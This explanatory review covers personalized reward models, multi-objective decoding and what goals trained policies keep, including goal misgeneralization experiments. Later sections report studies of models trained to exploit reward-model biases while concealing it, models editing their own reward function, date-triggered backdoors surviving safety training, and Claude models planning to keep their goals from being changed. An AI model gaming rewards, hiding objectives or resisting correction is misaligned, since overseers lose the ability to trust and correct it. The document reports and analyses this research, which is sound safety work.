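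In experiments with 20 to 100 raters, accuracy on new people rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. But Barreto and colleagues also trained for longer when there were more raters, so each rater still ranked about the same number of pairs and the total number of rankings rose. The experiments therefore don't show how best to divide a fixed number of rankings among raters.

### Simulated raters with 13 likes and dislikes

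The researchers simulated the raters so that they could control how much the raters disagreed. The prompts and responses came from a version of the UltraFeedback dataset with about 61,000 training pairs and 985 test pairs. The researchers measured 13 features of each response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each rater gave every feature a weight of 1 (like) or −1 (dislike) and always chose the response with the higher weighted total. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. By default, a rater liked each feature with a probability of 0.7.

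Barreto and colleagues built the reward model from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google. They did not give it the 13 features, so it had to learn its own, 32 of them in the main comparisons. After training it on 60 raters, they adapted it to 500 new raters and tested how often it correctly predicted their choices.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
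| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 30 | 77% |
| 90 | 79% |

An ordinary reward model, trained without rater IDs and not adapted to anyone, was right 62.6% of the time. The new method was more accurate than this with ten comparisons from a new person, but less accurate with five or fewer. The raters were also unusually well suited to the method, because their preferences were weighted sums and they never chose inconsistently.

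Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a new rater's choices to two large language models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one. Both did about as well as chance. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and relied on their own standards of quality, which have little to do with vowels or adverbs. For a simulated rater who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with ten.

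Much stronger models have since superseded both, so these results are weak evidence about what current models can infer from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's reward from a few choices in its input. It also represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, but assumes the features are already known.

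### When reweightable features form

Barreto and colleagues tested whether an ordinary reward model already contains features that can be reweighted for a new person. They took the model trained without rater IDs, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer to ten choices from each new rater. The refitted model was right 62.9% of the time, practically the same as the 62.6% without adaptation. The reward-feature model reached 70.5% with the same number of choices. They take this as a sign that features learned without distinguishing between raters cannot capture how people differ.

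The design of the simulated raters makes this plausible. Since 70% of raters liked any given feature and 30% disliked it, each feature had an average weight of about 0.4. The sum of the 13 features is therefore nearly enough to predict the pooled choices, and training does little to make the model represent length and adverbs separately. Similarly, an agent that stores only action-values loses the distinction between food and water.

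When the network is given rater IDs, a single weighted sum of features is not enough, because the network has to predict that one rater will choose the longer response and another the shorter one. Lyle and Rowland's analysis of random rewards is consistent with this, because when all heads predict the same value function, every feature becomes a multiple of that function. Features that can be reweighted may therefore form only if the weights vary during training and the network can infer which weights apply.

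Another possible explanation is that the ordinary model had the useful features, but ten choices were too few to find them because its last layer had 1,024 weights to refit, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model. One could test this by freezing the ordinary network, using the 60 training raters' labelled choices to find 32 useful combinations of its features, and then adapting only the weights on those combinations to new raters. If accuracy rose to about 70%, the ordinary network must already have contained the useful features.

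Dividing a reward model into separate parts does not guarantee that it will adapt well to new users. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested several models that combine specialized networks, called experts, and adapted them to five simulated users with 50 examples per user. Two of these models predicted preferences less well after adaptation than before. A version trained to use few experts at a time improved the most.

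### Reward models in place of raters

In a further test, Barreto and colleagues used published reward models as raters. Developers had trained these models on real people's choices, so the models' preferences were not built from a known list of features. The researchers used eight models for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, another dataset of prompts and responses. In each round, one model stood in for the new person and the rest served as training raters.

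With 50 comparisons for adaptation, the reward-feature model in most cases matched or significantly outperformed both the ordinary model and the one with a refitted last layer. But the reward models agreed so often that the researchers kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. The results therefore apply to contested pairs rather than typical ones.

Each of these reward models also reflects the average opinion of many people. Barreto and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage with individual people, because averaging has probably removed some of the disagreement.

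### What the learned features mean

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same weighted sum at about the same time. A third version, *LoRe* (2025), adds the constraint that each person's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. It can therefore represent a person's dislike of long responses only if some feature rewards short ones.

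Shenfeld and colleagues point out that different sets of features can explain the same choices. In the earlier example, one could replace length and humour with their sum and their difference. Response A would then have φ = (1, 0.6) instead of (0.8, 0.2), and the person with weights (1, −0.5) would have weights (0.25, 0.75). The reward is still 0.7, and the rewards for all other responses and people are also unchanged. A learned feature therefore need not match any single thing that people care about, even if the model predicts their choices perfectly.

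This freedom also makes training unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues start from a singular value decomposition of the table of choices, which finds the main patterns of agreement and disagreement, and penalize large weights. Without either step, results varied more between training runs.

To find out what their features had captured, the researchers used a dataset in which language models played 84 users, each with two of 14 traits, such as a preference for concise or for verbose answers. They scored all responses on each learned dimension, then gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and asked it to label the dimension. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits used to create the dataset.

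This is encouraging, but the labelled dimensions are principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Many other sets of axes would predict the choices equally well, and data from different users could give different principal components. The labels also describe only what the reward model measures, which doesn't establish what a language model trained on that reward would pursue.

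### Tests with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues also tried their method on 28 volunteers, using the features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices determined the person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

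The study does not show how much of this came from adapting responses to each person, because nobody received responses adapted to someone else's weights. If most people liked, say, shorter answers, one adjustment for everyone might have won nearly as often.

Choosing the questions well means each person has to answer fewer of them. The system picks the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain given the answers so far. In tests with recorded preferences, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

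A larger comparison found much smaller benefits. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the choices of 1,287 people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models. Each person had about six conversations, half of which were used for testing. An ordinary reward model predicted 64.4% of the choices, and LoRe predicted 63.0%. This fits the simulated results, in which adapting to a person with five or fewer comparisons was worse than using the average.

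Cai and colleagues' own method keeps the weighted sum but learns a good starting point for the weights. During training, it repeatedly adapts the weights to a few of one person's choices, tests the result on that person's other choices, and adjusts the shared starting point so that the next adaptation works better. People whose choices the method predicts poorly have more influence on training.

This method reached 65.3% accuracy on PRISM, but that version used a newer pretrained reward model than most of the methods it was compared with. With the older reward model, it reached 64.9%, half a percentage point above the ordinary model. For the 10% of people whose preferences it predicted worst, its accuracy was 38%, which is below chance. Using more than two base reward functions brought no noticeable gain, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues saw improvement up to about six on partly simulated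 data.

With only a few conversations per person, a model may be unable to use more than two kinds of preference, so these results do not show that people have only two. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) describes an image-generation system in which each user's weights are the sum of a common vector and a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviation small, so the weights of a user who has made only a few choices stay close to the average.

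*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each annotator by a weight vector, as in LoRe, and combines such models with social choice functions, which are rules for turning individual rankings into a group decision.

### Making a language model follow the weights

Once a person's weights are known, the simplest way to produce responses that score well under them is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest φ · w_h. Barreto and colleagues tested this with up to 40 responses per prompt. The adapted reward model's choice beat the ordinary model's more often as n grew.

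If a whole response counts as one action, best-of-n is close to GPI in the second room, where one choice ends the episode. But best-of-n can only choose among the responses the language model generated.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine several language models while they write. Each model has learned to maximize one reward feature φᵢ, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a common reference model. The best policy under such a penalty gives a response y the probability

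πᵢ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( φᵢ(y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Now raise each model's probability to the power of its reward weight and multiply the results. If the weights add up to 1, the product is

π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · … ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( φ(y) · w / β )

This is the best policy for the weighted reward φ · w under the same penalty, and it needs no further training. Since a language model cannot go through all possible responses, Shi and colleagues apply the rule to one token, or piece of a word, at a time, choosing the token with the highest product.

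The two-room world shows how this differs from GPI. Suppose the responses are Left, Right, and Middle followed by A, B or C, where each choice is one token. There is no discount, β is 0.1, and the reference model picks every option in a room equally often.

| First token | Food model | Water model | Product for weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 87.8% | 0.004% | 0.006 |
| Right | 0.004% | 87.8% | 0.006 |
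| Middle | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0.122 |

The rule chooses Middle. In the second room, C has a probability of 12% under both models, and it wins there too. GPI over the food and water policies would have chosen Left or Right.

However, the rule chooses Middle mainly because the food model predicts that A will follow and the water model predicts B. If C gave nothing, the rule would still choose Middle and end up with A or B, worth 0.45, even though Left and Right are worth 0.5. GPI would avoid this mistake because it evaluates each stored policy under the new weights. The product would also choose correctly if it were applied to whole responses, so the error comes from applying it token by token. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce performance.

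The method needs the penalty because without it, the food model would always go Left and the water model always Right, and their probabilities would contain no information about C. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with four responses, in which two models trained without a penalty cannot be used to identify which of the other responses is the good compromise. GPI doesn't need a penalty because ψ also covers actions that no stored policy takes.

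*Rewarded soups* (2023) proposes averaging the models' parameters instead of their predictions, which takes less compute. Each model starts from the same pretrained network and trains on a different reward. For the weights (0.7, 0.3), one multiplies every parameter of the first model by 0.7, adds 0.3 times the matching parameter of the second, and runs the single network that results. This relies on the empirical finding that networks trained from the same starting point often still work well when their parameters are averaged.

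Shi and colleagues prove that averaging the models' parameters is not guaranteed to give the best policy for the weighted reward. Their example is an attention layer, which multiplies two sets of parameters together. Reversing the sign of both sets leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original and reversed versions equally sets all of these parameters to zero. But if the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters gives the same result as combining their predictions.

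In a test with three 7-billion-parameter models, trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining the models' predictions with equal weights earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging their parameters. However, combining predictions requires running all the models at once. Training a new model for each weighting balanced harmlessness and humour better, but would be impractical if every user had a different weighting.

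Combining models' predictions also worked with some negative weights. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained to give better answers with one trained to give safer answers, and the responses became more harmful as the weight on the safer model fell below zero. Averaging the models' parameters instead, with weights of 5 and −4, produced only a repeated word.

Neither method compares policies by their value under the new weights, so neither has GPI's guarantee. Both also need a separate language model for each reward feature, so a developer would have to train 32 language models before using either method with the 32 features that Barreto and colleagues' reward model learned.

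## What goal a policy keeps after training on many rewards

The reward-feature model keeps each person's weights in a separate list. Many networks train on varied rewards without such a list, and their designers see only that the finished policy scores well. The goal of such a policy, if it has one, depends partly on whether its inputs during training indicated which reward applied.

### When the policy cannot see the weights

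Suppose each episode of the two-room world draws its reward weights w at random, and nothing the policy observes depends on them. The policy then behaves the same way under all weights, so the successor features ψ of its behaviour from Start are the same in every episode. Its average return is

E[ ψ · w ] = ψ · E[ w ]

The best policy is therefore the one that is optimal for the average weights. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) come up equally often, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the best policy goes Middle and takes C.

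| Policy | Return on (1, 0) | Return on (0, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Middle, then C | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Left on (1, 0), Right on (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Middle followed by C is not optimal for either training reward. An observer who saw only the finished policy would conclude that its goal gives food and water equal weight, although no training episode rewarded both. Similarly, the ordinary reward model from the last section could only fit the pooled choices because it had no rater IDs.

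The policy in the last row needs information about which weights apply. If its input includes them, it earns a reward of 1 in every episode, and the average weights no longer matter.

This is a simple case of Ollivier's result that the best policy for rewards with the same task vector is optimal for their average, so the conclusion holds even if the reward is not a weighted sum of food and water. However, the dynamics must stay the same, and the weights must be independent of everything that happens in the episode. The conclusion describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

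The scale of the rewards matters too. If the reward in the food task is three times as large, the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (1.5, 0.5), and the best policy goes Left. If food is worth 1 in half the episodes and −1 in the other half, the average is zero and every policy does equally well. After training on varied rewards, a policy of this kind therefore keeps a preference only for features whose weights don't average to zero.

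Suppose a sign at Start gives partial information about the reward by showing "food" or "water", and is right with probability p. After seeing "food", the policy should act on the weights (p, 1 − p). Left is then worth p and Middle is worth 0.63, so the best policy ignores a sign that is right 60% of the time and follows one that is right 70% of the time.

A policy can use memory in place of the sign. Suppose the weights stay the same for two episodes and the policy remembers the reward from the first. Taking C both times earns 1.26 in total but doesn't reveal the task, because C gives a reward of 0.7 on either one. Going Left first earns 0.5 on average and reveals the task, so the policy can earn 1 in the second episode, for a total of 1.5. The best policy therefore starts by going Left, even though the average weights don't favour it.

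### Four readings of a policy that follows the sign

Now suppose the sign is always accurate, and training has produced a network that goes Left for food and Right for water. There are at least four ways to describe its goal.

The policy may have fixed weights over something the tasks share besides food and water, since fixed weights on those alone would favour the same plan in every episode. For example, suppose both doors are locked and one kind of key opens either. Keys have a weight of zero on every task, but the agent needs one before it can earn any reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect that, other things being equal, policies will learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. They argue that a wider range of tasks would break many accidental correlations but that some might remain, such as the correlation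 between reward and acquiring resources, which many real tasks require. If they are right, training on more rewards could strengthen a proxy of this kind.

Alternatively, the policy may infer the weights from context and always aim to score well on whatever is being rewarded. Paul Christiano defends a version of this in a comment on Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward tends to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour it. Varied rewards might make this more likely. Turner himself notes that on a broad curriculum, many tasks may jointly reinforce thinking about reward, while each task reinforces its own skills only narrowly. He adds that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities without thinking about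 reward.

A third possibility is a library of policies, each with its own proxy and triggered by its own context. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, calls this an if-else compromise and contrasts it with a weighted compromise, which trades its goals off in every context. His example is a company that maximizes profit but would switch to disaster relief if a disaster struck nearby. A company that weighed the two goals would also donate to disaster relief elsewhere. A library might form because training corrects behaviour in the contexts where it occurs, which puts little pressure on the policies to be consistent with each other. Turner similarly describes policies early and midway through training as collections of heuristics that different contexts activate.

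Finally, the policy may have no separable goal, because training doesn't have to produce a part that plays the role of the reward weights w. Christiano agrees with Turner that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably can't be described purely as optimizing something. Kokotajlo suggests that a system's goals may be stable only in situations similar to its training, and that in other situations it could act unpredictably but still competently. Ngo and colleagues don't settle how much existing policy networks plan towards internal goals, but they expect such planning to become more common.

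These readings make different predictions about what happens if the sign or the reward changes after training has stopped.

| Reading | Sign shows half food, half water | No sign | Sign shows food, but only water earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights on food and water | Middle, then C | Middle, then C | Middle, then C |
| Weights inferred from context | Middle, then C | Tests a door, then adapts | Left, then Right after seeing the reward |
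| Library of triggered policies | Left or Right | A default, perhaps Left | Left every time |
| No separable goal | No general prediction | No general prediction | No general prediction |

The first row describes a policy that ignored the sign in training and earned only 0.63. A policy with fixed weights on keys could follow the sign perfectly, but it would keep collecting keys after they stopped being useful. The second row applies only if the policy can remember rewards. Without memory, it would go Middle and take C if there were no sign, just like the policy in the first row.

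### Would training produce a policy that seeks reward?

Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward to a completed task when it can have only one of them. He argues that such agents are not the likely result of training, at least with policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. If an agent is rewarded for putting away trash, the reward strengthens the computations that led it to do so. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already influencing the agent's choices.

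He also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't pursue fitness itself.

Christiano considers the comparison with humans weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for policies that earn high reward. He also points out that "complete the task" earns as much as "get reward" only if completing the task always earns the most reward available in training, which he calls an extremely strong condition. If human raters sometimes reward answers that merely look right, for example, a policy that aims for high ratings will earn more reward than one that aims to be right.

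In the same discussion, Steve Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If the task and the reward agree in the first examples, the agent may adopt completing the task as its goal. Once it understands its situation well enough, it could avoid exploring cases where the task and the reward differ, so training would never correct that goal.

The disagreement is partly about which cases training will include, but it also depends on what "seeking reward" means. Kokotajlo distinguishes a system that tries to get reinforced from one that does whatever the training process would have reinforced. The two behave alike during ordinary training but may differ once training ends, or if they can edit the code that scores them.

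Kokotajlo and two colleagues, Thomas and Eli, estimated how likely various goals were to be prominent in Agent-3, a fictional AI system from the AI 2027 scenario. The estimates can add up to more than 100% because several goals may be prominent at once.

| Goal or mixture | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting reward or reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including widely useful goals such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
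| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

All three forecasters gave at least an 80% probability to a compromise that depends on context, but their probabilities for reward differed by a factor of ten. They call themselves extremely uncertain, so their guesses show where they disagree but are weak evidence of how real systems will turn out.

### Keys, chests and coins

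*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment much like the example with keys. An agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

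In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. This behavior fits a policy that puts a fixed weight on keys, even though keys had zero weight in the reward, but it also fits a simpler rule of approaching any key in view. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because rewards for them would have come more often than rewards for chests.

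They call such failures goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new situation the agent remains capable but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

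An agent that ignores the coin may still pick it up by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate near 60% is therefore little evidence that the trained agent was pursuing the coin.

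Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about half the time, it would have missed only about one coin in every 100 of these training levels. Training in this game therefore favoured the reward even over a proxy that agreed with it almost perfectly.

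*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze where Langosco and colleagues' agent had to find cheese. When they placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right, the agent kept using that location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

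Kokotajlo describes a maze policy of this kind as an if-else rule that sends the agent to the top-right corner and, once there, to the cheese. In tests, the agent walked past cheese elsewhere in the maze. This suggests a library more than a weighted compromise, since an agent that valued cheese everywhere would presumably have taken it when it was nearby.

All these experiments kept the reward function fixed and varied where objects were or how many there were, so the results don't directly show what happens when reward weights vary. They do suggest a limit on what varying the weights could achieve. Suppose CoinRun rewarded coins in some levels and gems in others, but always placed both at the right-hand end. Running right would still earn the full reward on every task, so varying the weights would not help remove that proxy.

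### Two parts of one agent with different preferences

The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated the value of each situation, and an actor, which used those estimates in training to learn which actions to take. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images with and without a visible coin. It assigned much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference.

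They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

Unlike a successor-feature agent, which chooses actions directly from ψ · w, an actor–critic agent can have values and choices that diverge like this. Someone who found the critic's values inside the network could therefore mistake them for the goal that guides the agent's behaviour.

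Langosco and colleagues test whether behaviour is goal-directed by comparing two explanations of a path: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and a mixture of "devices", which are policies that were not optimized for anything. They count the path as goal-directed if it is more likely under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

In a small grid world, each possible goal was to reach one of the accessible squares. A path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, so the estimated probability that it came from an agent was 0.9999. For a path that got stuck after the starting position changed, the figures were 72 and 69, and the estimated probability was about 0.07.

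This gives the idea of "no separable goal" a testable meaning in a small environment. But the result depends on which goals are on the list, so a policy that pursues a missing one may look like a device. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in large environments. Success would show only that a goal summarizes the behaviour well, because the method uses only the policy's behaviour and not its internal workings.

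### A model trained to please reward models

Language models can exploit biases in reward models to score well without giving better answers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 exercise by Anthropic in which four human teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

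A model like this could have learned a separate habit for each bias or a general aim of pleasing reward models. Suppose it was trained with a reward model that overrates answers with numbered lists and answers that end in a question. It then learns that the reward model also overrates long titles, which had never earned it a reward. A model with separate habits would have no reason to change, but a model that aimed to please the reward model would start writing long titles. This is why researchers test such models on biases held out of training.

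Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of the model and its training data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. In the Alignment Forum version, they say that the replication's generalization to new cases shows it has internalized the misaligned objective. They also report that it withstands black-box red-teaming, in which testers try to expose a problem using only prompts and responses.

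If their interpretation is correct, a language model can keep the same aim while its behaviour changes with what it predicts will score well. This is close to inferring the reward weights from context. But the researchers set out to create this aim, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training on many rewards would produce one. It is better evidence that conversations alone may not reveal such an aim once it exists.

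### Looking for values inside language models

A more direct approach is to look for quantities in a network that correspond to rewards or values. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 70B, a language model that could solve simple reinforcement learning problems presented in its prompt. Its parameters did not change during a problem, so it had to use its internal activity to keep track of what it had learned.

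The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for temporal difference errors in the model's activity. A temporal difference error is the gap between a stored action-value and the target that Q-learning moves it towards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some of these features closely matched temporal difference errors. Intervening on them affected the model's computation of both errors and action-values, which is stronger evidence than a correlation alone.

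Ngo and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can carry out goal-oriented reinforcement learning internally. The result does show that a network can work out values for rewards that appear only in its context, as the second reading requires. But the model was trained only to predict the next token and was never rewarded for earning points in these problems. It may compute values because they help it predict a learner's next action. Like the arm-reaching agent, it could represent a reward without having that reward as its goal.

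In a 2025 update to their paper, Ngo and colleagues describe several other studies of goals and values in language models. In one, Mazeika and others found that recent models have broad, coherent preferences, which satisfy the axioms of utility theory more closely as the models become more capable. One would expect this from fixed weights, although consistent answers to questions about preferences don't necessarily predict how a model acts.

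Other studies in their review fit different readings. Denison and others rewarded models for mild ways of gaming their tasks. The models occasionally went on to edit their own reward function, which they hadn't been trained to do, as though they had a general aim of scoring well. Hubinger and others trained models to behave well or badly depending on the date in the prompt. The behaviour often survived later safety training, especially in the largest models, which shows that a policy tied to a trigger can persist when training doesn't activate the trigger.

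Betley and others fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also began to behave harmfully in unrelated contexts. We would not expect this if the models had a library of rules in which the rule for writing code was isolated from the others. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may have reversed a general representation of desirable and undesirable behaviour. In terms of reward weights, it would be as if training on one task had changed the sign of a weight that all the tasks share.

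A language model's goals may also come partly from text it was trained on before it received any reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, two models could train on the same rewards and generalize differently because they started with different characters. Kokotajlo cites a preliminary experiment that is consistent with this, in which training models on documents about reward hacking made them more likely to do it. The average-weights result doesn't address this possibility, because it assumes that training finds the best policy from any starting point.

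### Why good scores fit several goals

If the network with the sign earns the full reward on both tasks, it may be comparing the displayed weights with its predictions, or it may have stored two rules, "food means Left" and "water means Right". Showing it half food and half water would distinguish the two, because it would go to C only if it were comparing weights with predictions.

If it passes that test, a library with a third rule would explain the result equally well, because the coverage set for the two-room world contains three policies. Three rules with the right triggers are enough for every non-negative weighting, so scores on such tasks can't distinguish this library from a network that works out its choice from the weights.

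Larger problems make it harder to explain success by memorized policies. In the corridor with 20 features, a coverage set needs 1,024 policies. If a network trained on 50 weightings does well on thousands of others, it can't simply have memorized a complete policy for each. But it could still have learned ten local rules, one for each room, that pick whichever of the two goods has the larger weight. A library of such rules differs little from a policy that uses the weights as input.

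A clearly specified reward can also leave open which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had rewarded colour and shape equally, so the reward alone could not determine which one the agent would follow.

This is related to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour. Some rewards can never be distinguished because they rank all policies the same way, as the weights (1, 0) and (2, 0) do. Others would lead to different choices, but only in situations the observer hasn't tested, so new tests can help distinguish them.

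Tests also have to cover choices that the policy doesn't normally face. The agents trained at (0.7, 0.3) and (1, 0) both went Left from Start, and their different choices in the second room mattered only when the weights changed.

The problem is harder if a policy has reasons of its own to score well. Mallen's *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that would lead a system to act in ways that training selects for. A fitness-seeker wants reward or influence after training for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge pursues a set of proxies that happen to work well in training.

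If only one behaviour is best in training, any optimal system will show it, whatever its goal. A schemer might have fixed weights on something no task rewarded and still adapt to every change in reward, because scoring well helps it reach deployment. So even perfect adaptation to changing rewards would not rule out a fixed goal. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments by Greenblatt and others in which Claude models planned beyond the current episode to keep their learned goals from being changed.

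Mallen also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which he thinks may be the main source of an AI system's motivations. The model covers only what selection favours during training, but a system's aims could change later through memory or communication with other copies.

Evidence from inside a network could help where behaviour does not, if researchers test how the representation affects the network's choices. In the two-room world, they could look for two internal quantities that track the weights on food and water, then raise the one for water while the sign still shows food. If the network went Right, those quantities would influence its choice much as w does. If it also took C when the two quantities were equal, a pair of fixed rules would be a poor explanation. Neither result would show whether the network pursued food and water for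 their own sake or because it expected them to be rewarded. To test that, researchers would also have to offer it food that no longer earned a reward and make sure it knew this.
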